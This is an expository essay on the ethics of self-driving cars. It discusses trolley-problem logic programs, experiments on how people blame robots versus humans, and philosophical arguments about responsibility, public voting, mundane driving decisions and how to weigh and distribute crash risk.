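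The program cannot determine whether the doctrine of double effect is right. In Foot's hospital case, a program that follows the simple version of the doctrine would permit making the lethal gas, unless someone had separately listed that act as forbidden. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord defend their choice of principle partly by citing research in which people's answers followed the doctrine regardless of their background or the order of the dilemmas. Other experiments have found that the order does affect answers, and even stable answers would show only that people reason this way.

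A correct verdict from one of these programs therefore shows that the verdict follows from the principle, given the description. That can be useful, because writing a principle as code forces its author to be exact and exposes consequences that are easy to miss in prose, such as the disagreement between double and triple effect about the loop case. But a correct verdict is weak evidence of moral competence, because a competent agent also has to pick out the morally relevant facts, and here people had already done that. The programs' correct answers mostly confirmed what their authors had put in. Winfield's robot had similar help, since the researchers gave it the hole's location, but its test could go wrong in ways they hadn't foreseen, and the 14 failed rescues revealed a defect in the design.

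Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also hope to check whether other people's systems comply with the doctrine, and they explain that behaviour alone would not be enough to show this. Suppose two self-driving cars each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. If one of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can, only the other has complied with the doctrine.

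To distinguish moral competence from moral performance, a checker needs access to a system's intentions. They consider this impossible for a system whose inner workings nobody can inspect. Asking the system what it intends would mean relying on it to answer honestly. Their program also could not yet handle uncertainty, such as a car that will *probably* miss the dog.

### Do people hold robots to a different standard?

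The logic programs were designed to reproduce judgments about what a *person* may do. Those judgments are the right target for a robot only if people apply the same norms to robots. In 2015, Bertram Malle, Matthias Scheutz and colleagues published two online experiments with 316 participants that suggested people do not. According to *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), participants expected robots, more than humans, to sacrifice one person to save four. They also blamed a robot more than a human for failing to do so.

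Members of the same team could not reliably repeat the effect. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, by Malle, Scheutz and their colleagues, reports three further experiments. In the first two, a runaway train in a coal mine is about to kill four miners, and a repairman, a repair robot or a stationary artificial intelligence can switch it onto a side rail where it will kill one. In the third, the agent can drop a heavy cart onto the track instead. Participants read what the agent did and rated on a slider how much blame it deserved. Drawings showed the robot either as a plain machine or as a humanoid.

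The table gives the average blame for sacrificing the one miner minus the average blame for doing nothing. A positive number means people blamed the agent more for the sacrifice.

| Experiment | Participants | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, neutral wording, mechanical robot | 633 in all | +20.1 | −7.4 |
| Second, mechanical robot | 941 | +18.1 | +13.4 |
| Third, text only | 423 in all | +30.7 | 0 |
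| Third, with a picture of a mechanical robot | 423 in all | +17.7 | −5.1 |

The human figure is higher in every row, so there may well be a real difference, but the statistical evidence for it is weak. The second experiment had the most participants, and the researchers call it a failure to replicate. In the third, they report a *p* value of 0.031 for the text-only comparison, but their test statistic implies about 0.06 on the usual two-sided test. The value for the comparison with pictures was 0.08. By the usual standard, only the first experiment found a significant difference.

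In the first experiment, the difference in blame between humans and robots disappeared when the scenario was worded as directing the train "toward the single miner" instead of switching it onto the side rail. None of the three experiments found a reliable difference when participants judged whether the agent's choice was morally wrong, instead of how much blame it deserved.

Many participants (35.5% in the first experiment) also rejected the idea that a machine could deserve blame. Some of them set the slider to zero, which lowered the robots' averages. The gap between sacrifice and inaction remained when the researchers excluded these participants.

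Malle, Magar and Scheutz later ran three studies of a military dilemma, reported in *AI in the Sky*, and concluded that people apply the same norms to artificial agents as to humans but assign them different amounts of blame. For an earlier study, Scheutz and Malle wrote a version of the rescue story in which the agent uses the one person as a means to save the others, as in the footbridge case. Participants judged the sacrifice more wrong and more blameworthy than inaction, whether the agent was a robot or a human. They therefore did not want a robot that would sacrifice one person whenever doing so would save four.

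The pattern of blame does not seem to be limited to Americans. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz compared participants in Japan and the United States in two experiments and described the two groups' judgments of robots as parallel. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* cites a collection of more than 80 randomized experiments, whose authors concluded that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. This would explain why someone might excuse a person who could not bring himself to throw the switch more readily than a robot that hesitated in the same way.

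### Human-looking robots and innocent victims

Malle and Scheutz concluded that the robot's appearance also matters. Participants blamed the humanoid robot much as they blamed the human but blamed the mechanical robot differently, even though the text describing the two robots was identical. In the first experiment, however, the direct comparison between the two robots was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.11), and a difference between the human and only one of the robots does not show that the robots differ from each other.

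In a Finnish project, participants read about a trolley-like choice made by a human, an ordinary robot or one of two robots with more human features, and saw pictures of them. According to Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception of the Morality of Their Decisions*, people considered the humanoid robots' decisions less ethical than the same decisions by a human or a traditional-looking robot. The researchers called their paper *Moral Uncanny Valley* (2021), after the idea that machines that look almost human make people uneasy. In Malle and Scheutz's experiments, by contrast, a human-like appearance brought judgments of the robot closer to those of a person. Both results suggest that participants given only a short description of "a robot" imagine very different things.

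The trolley format may have exaggerated people's wish for robots to save the larger number. In the standard case, the only alternative is to do nothing, so a preference for a robot that saves four people could just be a preference for a robot that acts. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, on a rescue in which doing nothing was not an option. The rescuer could save either one innocent victim of an accident or the two people who had caused it. Participants judged a robot more favourably when it saved the innocent person. This fits the surveys in which people wanted self-driving cars to spare law-abiding pedestrians over jaywalkers. Winfield's robot could not have acted on this preference, because its danger scores do not reflect who caused the accident.

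## Philosophical arguments about realism, responsibility and who should decide

Winfield's robot did not factor in who had caused an accident, and most trolley cases leave this out too. Philosophers who doubt that such cases can guide the design of self-driving cars often start from omissions like this one. They also object that a real car will rarely face a clear-cut choice between two deaths, that engineers may not write driving behaviour as explicit rules, and that a divided society needs a fair way to decide more than it needs a moral theory. Keeling (2019) answers most of these objections in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*. His answers are more convincing when he uses a trolley case to refute a principle than when he uses one to find a principle for cars to follow.

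### Can a car lose control and still choose?

In a trolley case, a collision is unavoidable but the agent still controls who gets hurt. Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, suspects that these two conditions rarely hold together in a real car. One reason is that when one part of a car's system fails, other parts are likely to fail too, so a car that can no longer avoid a collision may also be unable to choose whom to hit.

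Suppose instead that the car works perfectly and a pedestrian suddenly appears in front of it at the mouth of a tunnel. It can hit her or the tunnel wall. Himmelreich considers two versions:

- At low speed, the car has time to choose, but the harms are unequal. The pedestrian might die, while a passenger whose car hits the wall might only be injured.
- At high speed, either collision would be fatal, as in a standard trolley case. But a car going fast enough to make the passenger's death certain is probably going too fast to steer away from the pedestrian.

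The low-speed version leaves a real choice but makes a poor thought experiment, because the two options differ in both how bad the harm is and who suffers it. Someone who answers "hit the wall" may think that passengers should bear the risks of driving, or just that an injury is better than a death.

Himmelreich offers this only as a worry, because it depends on engineering facts he cannot settle. Like Lin, he accepts that programmers have to prepare even for rare situations, so he does not argue that trolley cases are too rare to matter.

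A rough calculation casts doubt on his claim about high speeds. Suppose a car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and can move two metres sideways in one second. At a speed of *v* metres per second, it needs *v*²/16 metres to stop and *v* metres to steer around someone. At 36 km/h, it needs about 6 metres to stop and 10 to steer, so it could stop for anyone it could steer around. At 100 km/h, it needs about 48 metres to stop but only 28 to steer, so if a pedestrian appears 40 metres ahead, the car can swerve but can't stop in time.

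Fast cars therefore do sometimes have a choice, but the results are uncertain. If the car brakes hard over those 40 metres, it will hit the pedestrian at about 41 km/h, which she may survive, whereas a swerve at high speed could end in many ways. Himmelreich's problem of unequal harms also arises mainly when one potential victim is inside the car. If the car has to hit one of two pedestrians, either would suffer similar harm at any given speed.

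Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, raises a more practical doubt about control. A car that leaves the road may hit obstacles, lose its grip or roll over, and current systems cannot reliably detect a person's age or gender, or always count the people ahead. He concludes that cars should brake by default until they can manage these uncertainties. Most people in Meder and colleagues' experiments also preferred braking as the default. Hölzer works for Mercedes-Benz, although he wrote the article as a doctoral student. A braking rule would suit a carmaker, which would never have to explain why its car had swerved into someone, but the technical reasons for the rule are good.

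### Ideal gases and a skidding motorcyclist

Keeling is willing to grant that cars will never meet a trolley case. It would follow that trolley cases are irrelevant only if imagined cases mattered solely when they were going to happen, and he thinks physics shows that this is false. The ideal gas law,

*PV* = *nRT*,

relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature. It describes a gas whose particles take up no space and collide without losing energy. No such gas exists, yet the law predicts the behaviour of real gases well in a broad range of conditions. Trolley cases, Keeling argues, can similarly show how one feature of an act affects whether it is permissible.

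Keeling applies the method to a remark by Julian De Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez, who wrote that the main safety goal for any driver is to avoid harm and that trolley dilemmas will do little to help cars achieve it. He takes them to mean that harm is the only thing that matters morally, and offers a counterexample. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can either brake, in which case he will slide into the pedestrians and kill them, or accelerate into him, which will kill him but save them.

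Ramming the motorcyclist would cause the least harm, but Keeling presumes that it is morally permissible for the car to brake instead. If he is right, something besides the amount of harm must matter, and he suggests that this is the difference between doing harm and allowing it.

This kind of argument doesn't need a realistic case, because a principle that is supposed to hold always is false if it gives the wrong answer in one imaginable situation. But Keeling has refuted a stronger claim than his opponents made. A "main safety goal" need not be the only moral consideration. An engineer could also take "avoid harm" to mean that the car should not cause any, and then braking would be correct. And a principle that fails as a complete moral theory can still be a good instruction for a car if the situations it gets wrong hardly ever arise.

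The comparison with gases is also limited. Physicists know where the ideal gas law breaks down because they can measure real gases, but moral philosophers can only compare their judgments about an idealized case with those about a more realistic one, and these judgments may differ. When Gold and colleagues moved the trolley problem to a familiar setting, the effect of the agent's role reversed.

Keeling also hopes to get positive guidance from trolley cases. He argues that if Foot's distinction between negative and positive duties best explains our judgments, designers have good reason to make cars sensitive to the difference between killing and letting die. But more than fifty years of work on the trolley problem have not produced an explanation that most philosophers accept.

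Our judgments may have no good explanation. Joshua Greene found that most people reject pushing the man off the footbridge, but most accept using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor. It is hard to think of a moral reason for treating the two differently. The pattern also isn't stable, since most of Mikhail's respondents had rejected a case very similar to the trapdoor one. Himmelreich quotes the philosopher Shelly Kagan's worry that our intuitions about trolley problems respond to factors without "any genuine moral significance". If Kagan is right, we should be equally suspicious of our intuitions about cars in similar dilemmas. Designers would do better to start from more general judgments, such as that people who travel by car should not shift their risks onto people on foot.

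This pessimism is reasonable about the search for a hidden principle, but it doesn't justify rejecting every verdict about a case. Almost everyone is confident, without needing a theory, that the surgeon may not kill his patient for his organs. That verdict is enough to refute the principle that we should always minimize deaths. General judgments also leave a lot open. A designer who accepts "Don't shift risks onto pedestrians" still has to decide how much extra risk to a pedestrian would be too much if it saved four passengers, and that is difficult to do without thinking about cases.

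### Planning ahead and answering for the result

In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids (2016) describe a truck that leaves its lane and heads for a self-driving car with five passengers. The car can escape only by swerving onto the pavement, where it will probably kill an elderly pedestrian. Nyholm and Smids argue that the resemblance to a trolley case is misleading, partly because real outcomes are uncertain and partly because of who decides and when.

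People make the important decision long before an emergency, when they settle how to program a self-driving car. Engineers, lawyers, carmakers and ordinary citizens all have a stake in that decision, and they can negotiate for months and consider anything they think relevant. The person at the trolley switch has to decide alone and at once, knowing little more than how many people are on each track.

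Nyholm and Smids add that the difference in timing may affect which principle is right. Minimizing expected deaths may be a sensible aim for planners even if it would be a harsh standard for judging a driver in an emergency. One reason is that planners don't know who the victims will be. If six people are equally likely to be any of the five passengers or the pedestrian, each has a one-in-six chance of dying under a rule that saves the five and a five-in-six chance under a rule that protects the pedestrian. All six, including the one who will be killed, therefore have reason to accept the first rule in advance. The argument doesn't work for someone who never rides in such a car and so can only be the pedestrian.

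These points count more against copying one person's split-second verdict into a car than against discussing dilemmas at all. Lin drew the opposite lesson from the same fact, arguing that programmers with months to think have less excuse for getting it wrong. A planning committee can discuss a trolley case and then add whatever the case leaves out.

Responsibility is the hardest thing to add to trolley cases. Nyholm and Smids cite the philosopher Allen Wood, who points out that bystanders on a real railway usually cannot get at the switches. The law would forbid them to touch the equipment and would hold them criminally responsible for any death they caused. Because trolley cases require us to ignore all this, Wood concludes that they are useless for real moral questions. Nyholm and Smids think he may go too far, but they agree that nobody can plan for car crashes while ignoring responsibility.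 Someone has to decide in advance who must try to prevent crashes and who will be morally and legally responsible for them.

Keeling replies that leaving out one factor does not make the others irrelevant. If killing is morally different from letting die, that difference still matters in a crash where fault matters too. And if a trolley case has already refuted the claim that only harm matters, pointing out that responsibility also matters gives a second reason to reject it. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, add that philosophers could easily write thought experiments that specify who is legally liable or give the switch only an 80% chance of working.

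The reply succeeds as a defence of counterexamples, but it is less convincing when Keeling wants cars to respect the difference between killing and letting die. Responsibility helps to determine whether an action counts as killing or letting die, so it is not just a separate consideration to weigh against that difference. A car whose brakes have failed could resemble either Foot's driver, who cannot avoid killing, or Thomson's bystander, who can. Staying on course looks like killing if the manufacturer ignored a known defect, but the car is closer to the bystander if another driver's truck created the danger. An engineer would have to settle such questions before applying the distinction. Even the motorcyclist case depends on them, since many people would judge the car differently if it had caused the skid.

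### Written rules and learned behaviour

A verdict on a trolley case looks like a rule, such as "turn towards the smaller group". Himmelreich argues that such verdicts suit machines built top-down, from written principles. A neural network that learns bottom-up, from examples, may contain no identifiable rule about whom to spare, so philosophers who work on trolley cases may be giving advice that engineers cannot use.

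Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, explains what such training would involve. She expects self-driving cars to rely on a mathematical model called a partially observed Markov decision process. The car cannot observe everything on the road, so it keeps a set of probabilities, called a belief, about what is there. It takes an action, receives a reward or penalty, updates its belief and acts again. Over many attempts it learns a policy, which assigns an action to each belief. The best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

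*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

where *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards at each step, and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A car of this kind makes a long sequence of choices based on probabilities, unlike the bystander, who makes a single choice and knows what will follow. Roff says engineers would have to run the car through similar situations hundreds or thousands of times, and specify the right result in advance, to teach it to handle a trolley case. She concludes that the mathematics cannot help engineers unless they already know the right answer.

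That is true, but it is also a reason to do moral philosophy. The formula does not set the rewards, so somebody has to choose them and decide, for example, how much worse it is to hit a pedestrian than to injure a passenger. Keeling argues that trolley cases can help at this stage, because designers have to decide what is valuable before a car can calculate expected value.

He concedes that the design objection is decisive against one use of trolley cases, in the "collision optimisation algorithms" that some philosophers have proposed. These algorithms take a description of a dilemma and return the permitted actions. In Derek Leben's version, the car compares everyone's chance of survival under each action and chooses the action that is best for whoever has the lowest chance, but a real car is unlikely to have this information.

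Keeling would use trolley cases differently. He borrows a distinction from utilitarian ethics between a decision procedure, which is a method for making choices, and a criterion of rightness, which explains what makes a choice right. A utilitarian can believe that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness and still advise people to be kind and grateful instead of calculating. Similarly, philosophers could use trolley cases to explain what matters in a crash, and engineers could look for a design that respects it without programming the car to reason about it.

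Basl and Behrends show how much a car's behaviour can differ from the principle behind it. They imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible. One wants to train the car only on ordinary driving. The other wants to use half the training data for unavoidable accidents, although this could make the car worse at ordinary driving and so cause more accidents.

Suppose the first programmer's cars have ten unavoidable crashes a year, each of which will kill either one person or five. The cars haven't been trained for this choice and hit the larger group half the time, so they kill three people per crash on average, or 30 a year. The second programmer's cars always hit the one person, but they have 40 such crashes a year and kill 40 people. Anyone who would turn the trolley because five deaths are worse than one should choose the first programmer's cars, even though they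 often do the equivalent of leaving the trolley on course.

The example shows that a principle drawn from a trolley case may not settle what a car should do in a similar crash. Whether the conflict is real depends on the engineering. If the second programmer could add accident data without cutting back on ordinary driving, the car might do well at both. Engineers can also combine the two kinds of design. Basl and Behrends make their firmest claim about learning for the systems that detect lanes, vehicles and other objects, and a car could combine learned detection with a written rule about when to swerve.

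### A moral answer or a fair procedure

Even if engineers could program any rule they liked, people would still disagree about which one to choose, and Himmelreich thinks this makes the question political. He describes moral philosophy as the study of how individuals should act, and political philosophy as the study of how people who disagree about values can live under shared arrangements. In a trolley case, one person reaches a verdict, but a society needs a compromise that people with different verdicts can accept.

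Keeling agrees that rules for cars need broad acceptance but denies that this is enough. If a society chose an immoral rule, there would still be a moral reason to reject it. He also doesn't think that moral arguments make a law unacceptable to the public, since laws against theft and murder rest partly on moral arguments and most people support them.

The comparison with murder is not very helpful, because people agree about murder far more than they agree about trolley cases. Keeling also interprets "social choice" in the economists' technical sense, as a formula that converts everyone's preferences into a collective ranking, but Himmelreich's compromise could just as well come from negotiation or a parliament. Keeling's point about immoral rules still holds, because even a fair procedure needs limits on what it may decide, and people have to defend those limits with moral arguments.

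Jaques (2019), in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, objects that the Moral Machine asks about a single crash when the real choice is about a rule for all of them. In her words, "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". She asks what kind of world each rule would create:

- If cars spared children at the expense of the elderly, children could run around a supermarket car park in safety while old people risked their lives by going shopping.
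- If cars swerved onto the pavement to avoid anyone in the road, it would be safer to walk in the road.
- If cars spared only those pedestrians who crossed legally, the rule would amount to a death penalty for jaywalking.

The car park example is exaggerated. Cars move slowly there and can nearly always stop for everyone, so a rule only for unavoidable crashes would hardly ever apply. But Jaques is right that a verdict that seems acceptable in each crash can still produce a pattern that is hard to defend, such as a higher risk for old people every time they go out. Her argument fits Bigman and Gray's finding that most people, when asked which cars to allow on the road, rejected the one that took account of personal features.

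Policymakers also have options that a dilemma excludes. A city can install guardrails, add crossings and improve visibility around them so that fewer cars are unable to stop. For the dilemmas that remain, Jaques suggests that the right rule may involve chance, because it seems unfair to decide in advance who will lose in situations that depend so much on luck. Paulo and colleagues' respondents usually accepted a random rule when offered one.

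### Can votes justify a rule?

Noothigattu and colleagues proposed to settle such disagreements with a voting system built from Moral Machine answers. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the philosopher Hubert Etienne objects that the Moral Machine was meant only to describe what people believe, and that its methods are not sound enough to support real decisions by machines. In the abstract of *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, a talk at the University of Oxford, he calls theories of computational social choice a great danger for democracies.

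Harris (2019), in *The Immoral Machine*, attributes a four-step argument to the survey's supporters:

1. Find out what the public would prefer to happen.
2. Present the results as popular acceptance, and persuade owners and manufacturers that the cars have the best solutions.
3. Treat the citizens' agreement as a moral licence.
4. Program cars to spare or condemn people outside the vehicle when their deaths will save those inside.

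Harris thinks the experiment fails at every step. The third step is the most important, because a majority can agree to something it has no right to do. Jaques makes the same point, noting that the American constitution protects minorities from majority preferences.

The four steps, however, describe the Moral Machine survey unfairly. Many of its dilemmas could end with the passengers' deaths, and its creators never claimed that the results should settle policy.

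The survey's creators have since said they agree that policy experts should set the rules, not a referendum, but they think experts need to know what the public prefers. In their view, public opinion can break the tie when experts disagree, and experts who overrule the public should expect resistance and be ready to justify their decision. *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, by Bonnefon and colleagues, similarly argues that we need to understand people's moral preferences whether we want to accommodate them or change them.

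This is a good defense of the survey, but not of the voting system, which some of the same researchers helped to design. Under that system, a car in a dilemma that the law doesn't settle would act directly on the combined preferences, and no expert would review the choice.

Even if a majority may settle the question, it is doubtful that visitors to the Moral Machine website voted in any sense that could justify a rule. People in a referendum know that the result may bind everyone, can hear arguments beforehand, and have one vote each. The website's self-selected visitors had no guarantee of any of this. Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) expressed a similar view in the title of a letter to *Nature*: *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*.

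Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, two of the researchers who surveyed people about impartial rules, propose a middle way in a 2025 book that Hölzer reviews. They argue that the case for a policy is stronger the more it reflects public preferences and the better it fits the leading moral theories. Before counting a study's results, they would correct for any bias in its design, such as the lack of an option for equal treatment. If the verdict is still unclear, they would decide on the basis of human rights.

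Age is their example of an unclear verdict. The Moral Machine's results conflicted with those of Bigman and Gray's surveys, and the ethical theories also conflict. Kantian ethics forbids distinctions based on personal features, while a utilitarian would tend to save the young because they have more life ahead of them. They settle the question by appealing to the human right to equality, which favours ignoring age.

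Hölzer likes the proposal but notes that the tie-breaker may add little, since the right to equality repeats a conclusion that already follows from Kantian ethics. He also points out that human rights can rule out a policy without determining which of the remaining ones to choose.

Hölzer also questions one of the book's figures. Paulo and Kirchmair report that 81.6% of people in Bigman and Gray's study preferred to save more lives even when they could choose equal treatment. Hölzer suspects that Paulo and Kirchmair reversed the numbers and that 81.6% chose equal treatment. If so, the evidence that people prefer to save more lives is weaker than it looks, although the preference also appeared in Bigman and Gray's first study and in responses on the Moral Machine's sliders.

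### Approaching a crossing with a poor view

Himmelreich thinks the debate about crashes has drawn attention away from mundane situations, the ordinary moments of driving that don't seem to raise ethical questions. His main example is a car approaching a pedestrian crossing with limited visibility. A human driver who isn't sure whether someone is about to cross just slows down. Himmelreich gives two reasons why the same situation is harder for a self-driving car.

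The first is specificity. "Slow down" is too vague an instruction for a computer. The right speed depends, for instance, on whether another car is close behind and how many people are likely to be walking in that neighbourhood at that time of day. Drivers judge this by feel and would find it hard to state the rule they follow.

A car could learn from human drivers instead, but it would learn their faults as well. Himmelreich cites research showing that drivers tend to discriminate by age, race and income when giving way. Human driving is also an imperfect model because pedestrians may behave differently around self-driving cars. If they know the car will always stop, they can step out whenever they like.

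The second reason is scale. One person's driving makes little difference overall, but a manufacturer's software determines how all its cars approach every crossing. Suppose that driving more cautiously adds two seconds to each approach and cuts the chance of hitting someone from two in 100 million to one in 100 million. A driver who passes ten crossings a day would lose 20 seconds a day and prevent one collision about every 27,000 years. A fleet that passes ten million crossings a day would prevent about 36 collisions a year and add more than 5,500 hours of travel time every day.

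That is roughly 55,000 hours for each collision prevented. Someone has to decide whether preventing a collision is worth that much time, even though no one in this example has to choose between two victims. The people who lose the time are mostly not the people whose lives are at risk. Governments already make decisions like this when they set speed limits, but software would also settle the details that the law has so far left to each driver's judgment.

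Himmelreich lists other choices of this kind. Manufacturers could let passengers pay to override some safety settings when they are late for a meeting. How a car accelerates and brakes affects noise and emissions, which add up over millions of journeys. And if cars become very good at giving way, cities could let pedestrians cross anywhere, but would then have to decide whether people must signal before stepping into the road.

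Trolley cases are of limited use for these questions because they leave out travel time, noise and small probabilities. The surveys mostly leave them out too. Krügel and Uhl's study, which asked where a car should drive between two other road users, is one of the few to put a mundane situation to the public. Himmelreich would keep trolley cases, which he considers useful for teaching, experiments and comparing moral principles. But he complains that the ethical questions in ordinary driving are easy to miss, unlike the obvious one in a trolley case.

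His example from American law shows how easy this is. Damages for a death depend partly on the income that the victim's dependants have lost. If the average payout is $4 million in a rich neighbourhood and $1 million in a poor one, a manufacturer that wants equal expected costs per trip in both can accept four times the risk of killing someone in the poor one, so its cars would drive less carefully there. The cars would put poorer people at greater risk even if they never faced a dilemma and no programmer wrote a rule about wealth.

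## Philosophical and mathematical arguments about risk

A manufacturer that lets its cars drive less carefully in a poor neighbourhood slightly raises the risk to thousands of people, nearly all of whom will come to no harm, without choosing anyone to kill. Trolley cases contain no choices like this, because each option makes it certain who will die and who will survive. Some critics conclude that verdicts on trolley cases cannot guide decisions about risk. Keeling replies that they can, because we need to know how bad an outcome is before we can weigh its probability.

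### Why risk might change the moral question

Nyholm and Smids call reasoning about risk "categorically different" from reasoning about known outcomes. They list the uncertainties in their truck case before the car swerves towards the elderly pedestrian to save its five passengers. The car might identify the type of truck but not the weight of its load. The truck driver might steer back into her lane, or brake half a second before the crash. The passengers' chances would depend partly on their age and on whether they were wearing seat belts, and the pedestrian might step out of the way.

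These gaps matter morally as well as technically. Many people might object to swerving if it were certain to kill the pedestrian, yet accept a 1% chance of killing him to save five. If so, the highest risk they would accept lies somewhere between 1% and 100%, and the trolley case does not address where.

Fried (2012), in *What does matter?*, argues more broadly that, outside crime, nearly all the harm people do to others comes from useful activities that put unidentified people at some risk. In her view, principles drawn from trolley cases do not settle when such activities are permissible. If a rule against killing one person to benefit others also forbade any *chance* of killing someone, it would rule out driving to work, and if it allowed some chance, we would need to know how much.

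Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, borrows Fried's example of a city deciding whether to build a sports stadium, given a small risk that a construction worker will die. The real argument is about how much to spend on safety, not whether a life may be traded for sports entertainment.

Davnall uses the stadium example to argue against the philosopher Derek Parfit, who recommended asking first which acts would be wrong if we knew all the relevant facts, and only then how to respond to risk. A city that knew all the facts would know which worker was going to fall and could keep him at home. The city therefore learns very little about its actual decision by answering Parfit's first question.

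Noah Goodall, who had brought crash dilemmas to transport engineers in 2014, published *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* two years later. Keeling lists the article among the main challenges to trolley cases. A vehicle has to manage risk throughout a journey, whereas a trolley verdict applies only to the last second or two before a crash.

### Whether a crash is coming, and what a swerve would do

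When a car approaches someone at the kerb, a crash is possible but not certain, because the person may step out or may wait. The car can slow down, which causes a short delay, and most of the time nothing happens. Even when a crash is imminent, the outcome of each manoeuvre is still uncertain. If the car swerves, it may skid, or the pedestrian may jump the same way.

Trolley cases assume that a crash is certain and that the outcome of each manoeuvre is known. Prevention becomes the main task when it is uncertain whether a crash is coming. If the outcomes of the manoeuvres are uncertain, there may be no dilemma at all, because one option may turn out to be much riskier than the other. Davnall argues that swerving is the much riskier option.

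The argument depends on how tyres grip. A tyre can exert only a limited force on the road before it slides, and a sliding tyre grips less well than a rolling one. Braking and steering share this force, so a car that steers hard cannot also brake as hard as possible.

Suppose a car is travelling at 60 km/h when someone appears 13 metres ahead, and its tyres can provide at most 8 metres per second squared of acceleration in any direction. If it brakes in a straight line, it hits the person at about 30 km/h. To move two metres sideways in that distance, it must use roughly 60% of its grip for steering. Forces at right angles combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, so this leaves 80% for braking (0.6² + 0.8² = 1). The car would then hit anyone standing there at about 38 km/h.

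Those eight kilometres per hour matter because a pedestrian's risk of death rises steeply with speed. In one study Davnall cites, it was more than five times as high at 50 km/h as at 30. A swerving car may also spin and strike something side-on. In another study Davnall cites, a driver's risk of death at 30 mph was 3% in a frontal impact and 25% in a side impact.

Davnall concludes that a car whose own motion is the main danger should always brake in a straight line. The physics supports this as a default, but not in every case. If braking gives each of five people a 5% chance of dying and swerving gives one person a 10% chance, the expected number of deaths is 0.25 for braking and 0.10 for swerving. Swerving is then better unless the risk of losing control adds more than 0.15 expected deaths.

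Davnall answers, like Hölzer, that sensors cannot always count the people ahead, and adds that people in the road may scatter into the path of the swerve. Both are good reasons not to trust today's cars with the calculation, but better sensors would weaken the first. Davnall also limits the argument to crashes involving one vehicle. In the truck case, braking does little to protect the passengers because the truck would keep coming.

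### Keeling's formula

Keeling answers Nyholm and Smids with the standard model of decisions under risk. The car considers several ways the world might be, *ω*₁, *ω*₂ and so on, and has a credence in each one, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. In each of these possible worlds, an act leads to some outcome *x*. A utility function, *u*, gives every outcome a number for its moral value. The car should choose the act with the highest expected utility:

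*cr*(*ω*₁) · *u*(*x*₁) + *cr*(*ω*₂) · *u*(*x*₂) + … + *cr*(*ω*ₙ) · *u*(*x*ₙ)

A car approaches a person at the kerb, who may step out or wait. Suppose killing the person has a utility of −1,000, a needless stop has a utility of −1, and braking always prevents the crash. If the chance of the person stepping out is 2%, driving on has an expected utility of 0.02 × −1,000 = −20, and braking has 0.98 × −1 = −0.98, so the car should brake. It should drive on only if the chance is below about 0.1%.

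Keeling argues that uncertainty enters this formula through the credences, while trolley cases concern only the utilities. When the outcomes are known, the car's credence in a single world is 1. The utilities can reflect more than the number of deaths, because Keeling counts whether the car killed someone or let him die as part of the outcome.

His reply deals well with the pedestrian in the truck case. Suppose we think it would be wrong to kill him to save five people, because killing him is as bad as letting 20 people die. If the swerve is certain to kill him, it scores −20 and staying on course scores −5, so the car should stay. If the chance of killing him is 10%, the swerve scores −2 and the car should swerve. The verdict changes when the chance falls below 25%, even though our values stay the same, so the change doesn't prove that risk brings in new values.

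Still, the result depended largely on the number 20, which didn't come from the trolley verdict. The verdict implies only that killing the pedestrian is worse than letting five people die. If killing him is as bad as letting six people die, the car may accept up to an 83% chance of killing him, but if it is as bad as letting 500 die, the limit is 1%. We could narrow the range by asking about larger groups, but only if we assume that 20 deaths are exactly 20 times as bad as one.

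Hölzer says that Paulo and Kirchmair deny that the chance of a crash killing someone is the moral issue. He objects that lawmakers have to decide what moral weight a probability carries before a crash, and how to compare injuries of different severity. His objection is a problem for anyone who wants to settle the ethics first and add the probabilities later.

Spreading a risk over many people causes a deeper difficulty. Suppose one way of saving five people is certain to kill a bystander, and another exposes 100 bystanders to a 1% risk of death each. Both kill one person on average, so a utility function that just adds up killings scores them the same. Many people would probably find the second easier to accept, because no particular person is certain to die. An ambulance speeding through a town also spreads a risk over many people, though a smaller one.

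That reaction may be a mistake, in which case the formula needs no change. If it is correct, Keeling could keep the formula but adjust the utilities, counting "the car imposed a large risk on one person" as a bad feature of the outcome, which his broad definition of an outcome allows. But we couldn't learn from trolley cases how bad that feature is, because everyone's risk in them is either zero or 100%. Davnall quotes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who similarly argues that what risks we may impose on one person to save another is itself a moral question, not a calculation to perform after the moral thinking is over.

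### Least total risk, or least risk for the worst-off

When several people are at risk, a designer needs a rule for distributing that risk. Suppose a car can brake, which endangers a pedestrian, or swerve, which endangers a cyclist. Either way, its passenger may also be hurt. Let severity run from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the worst possible injury), and let a person's risk be the probability of a collision multiplied by the severity of that person's injury.

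| Manoeuvre | Person at risk | Probability × severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | Pedestrian | 0.20 × 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Brake | Passenger | 0.40 × 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Swerve | Cyclist | 0.15 × 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Swerve | Passenger | 0.10 × 0.20 | 0.02 |

Braking creates a total risk of 0.16 and swerving 0.14, so a car that minimizes total risk swerves. A car that minimizes the risk to the worst-off person brakes, because braking exposes nobody to a risk above 0.08, while swerving exposes the cyclist to 0.12.

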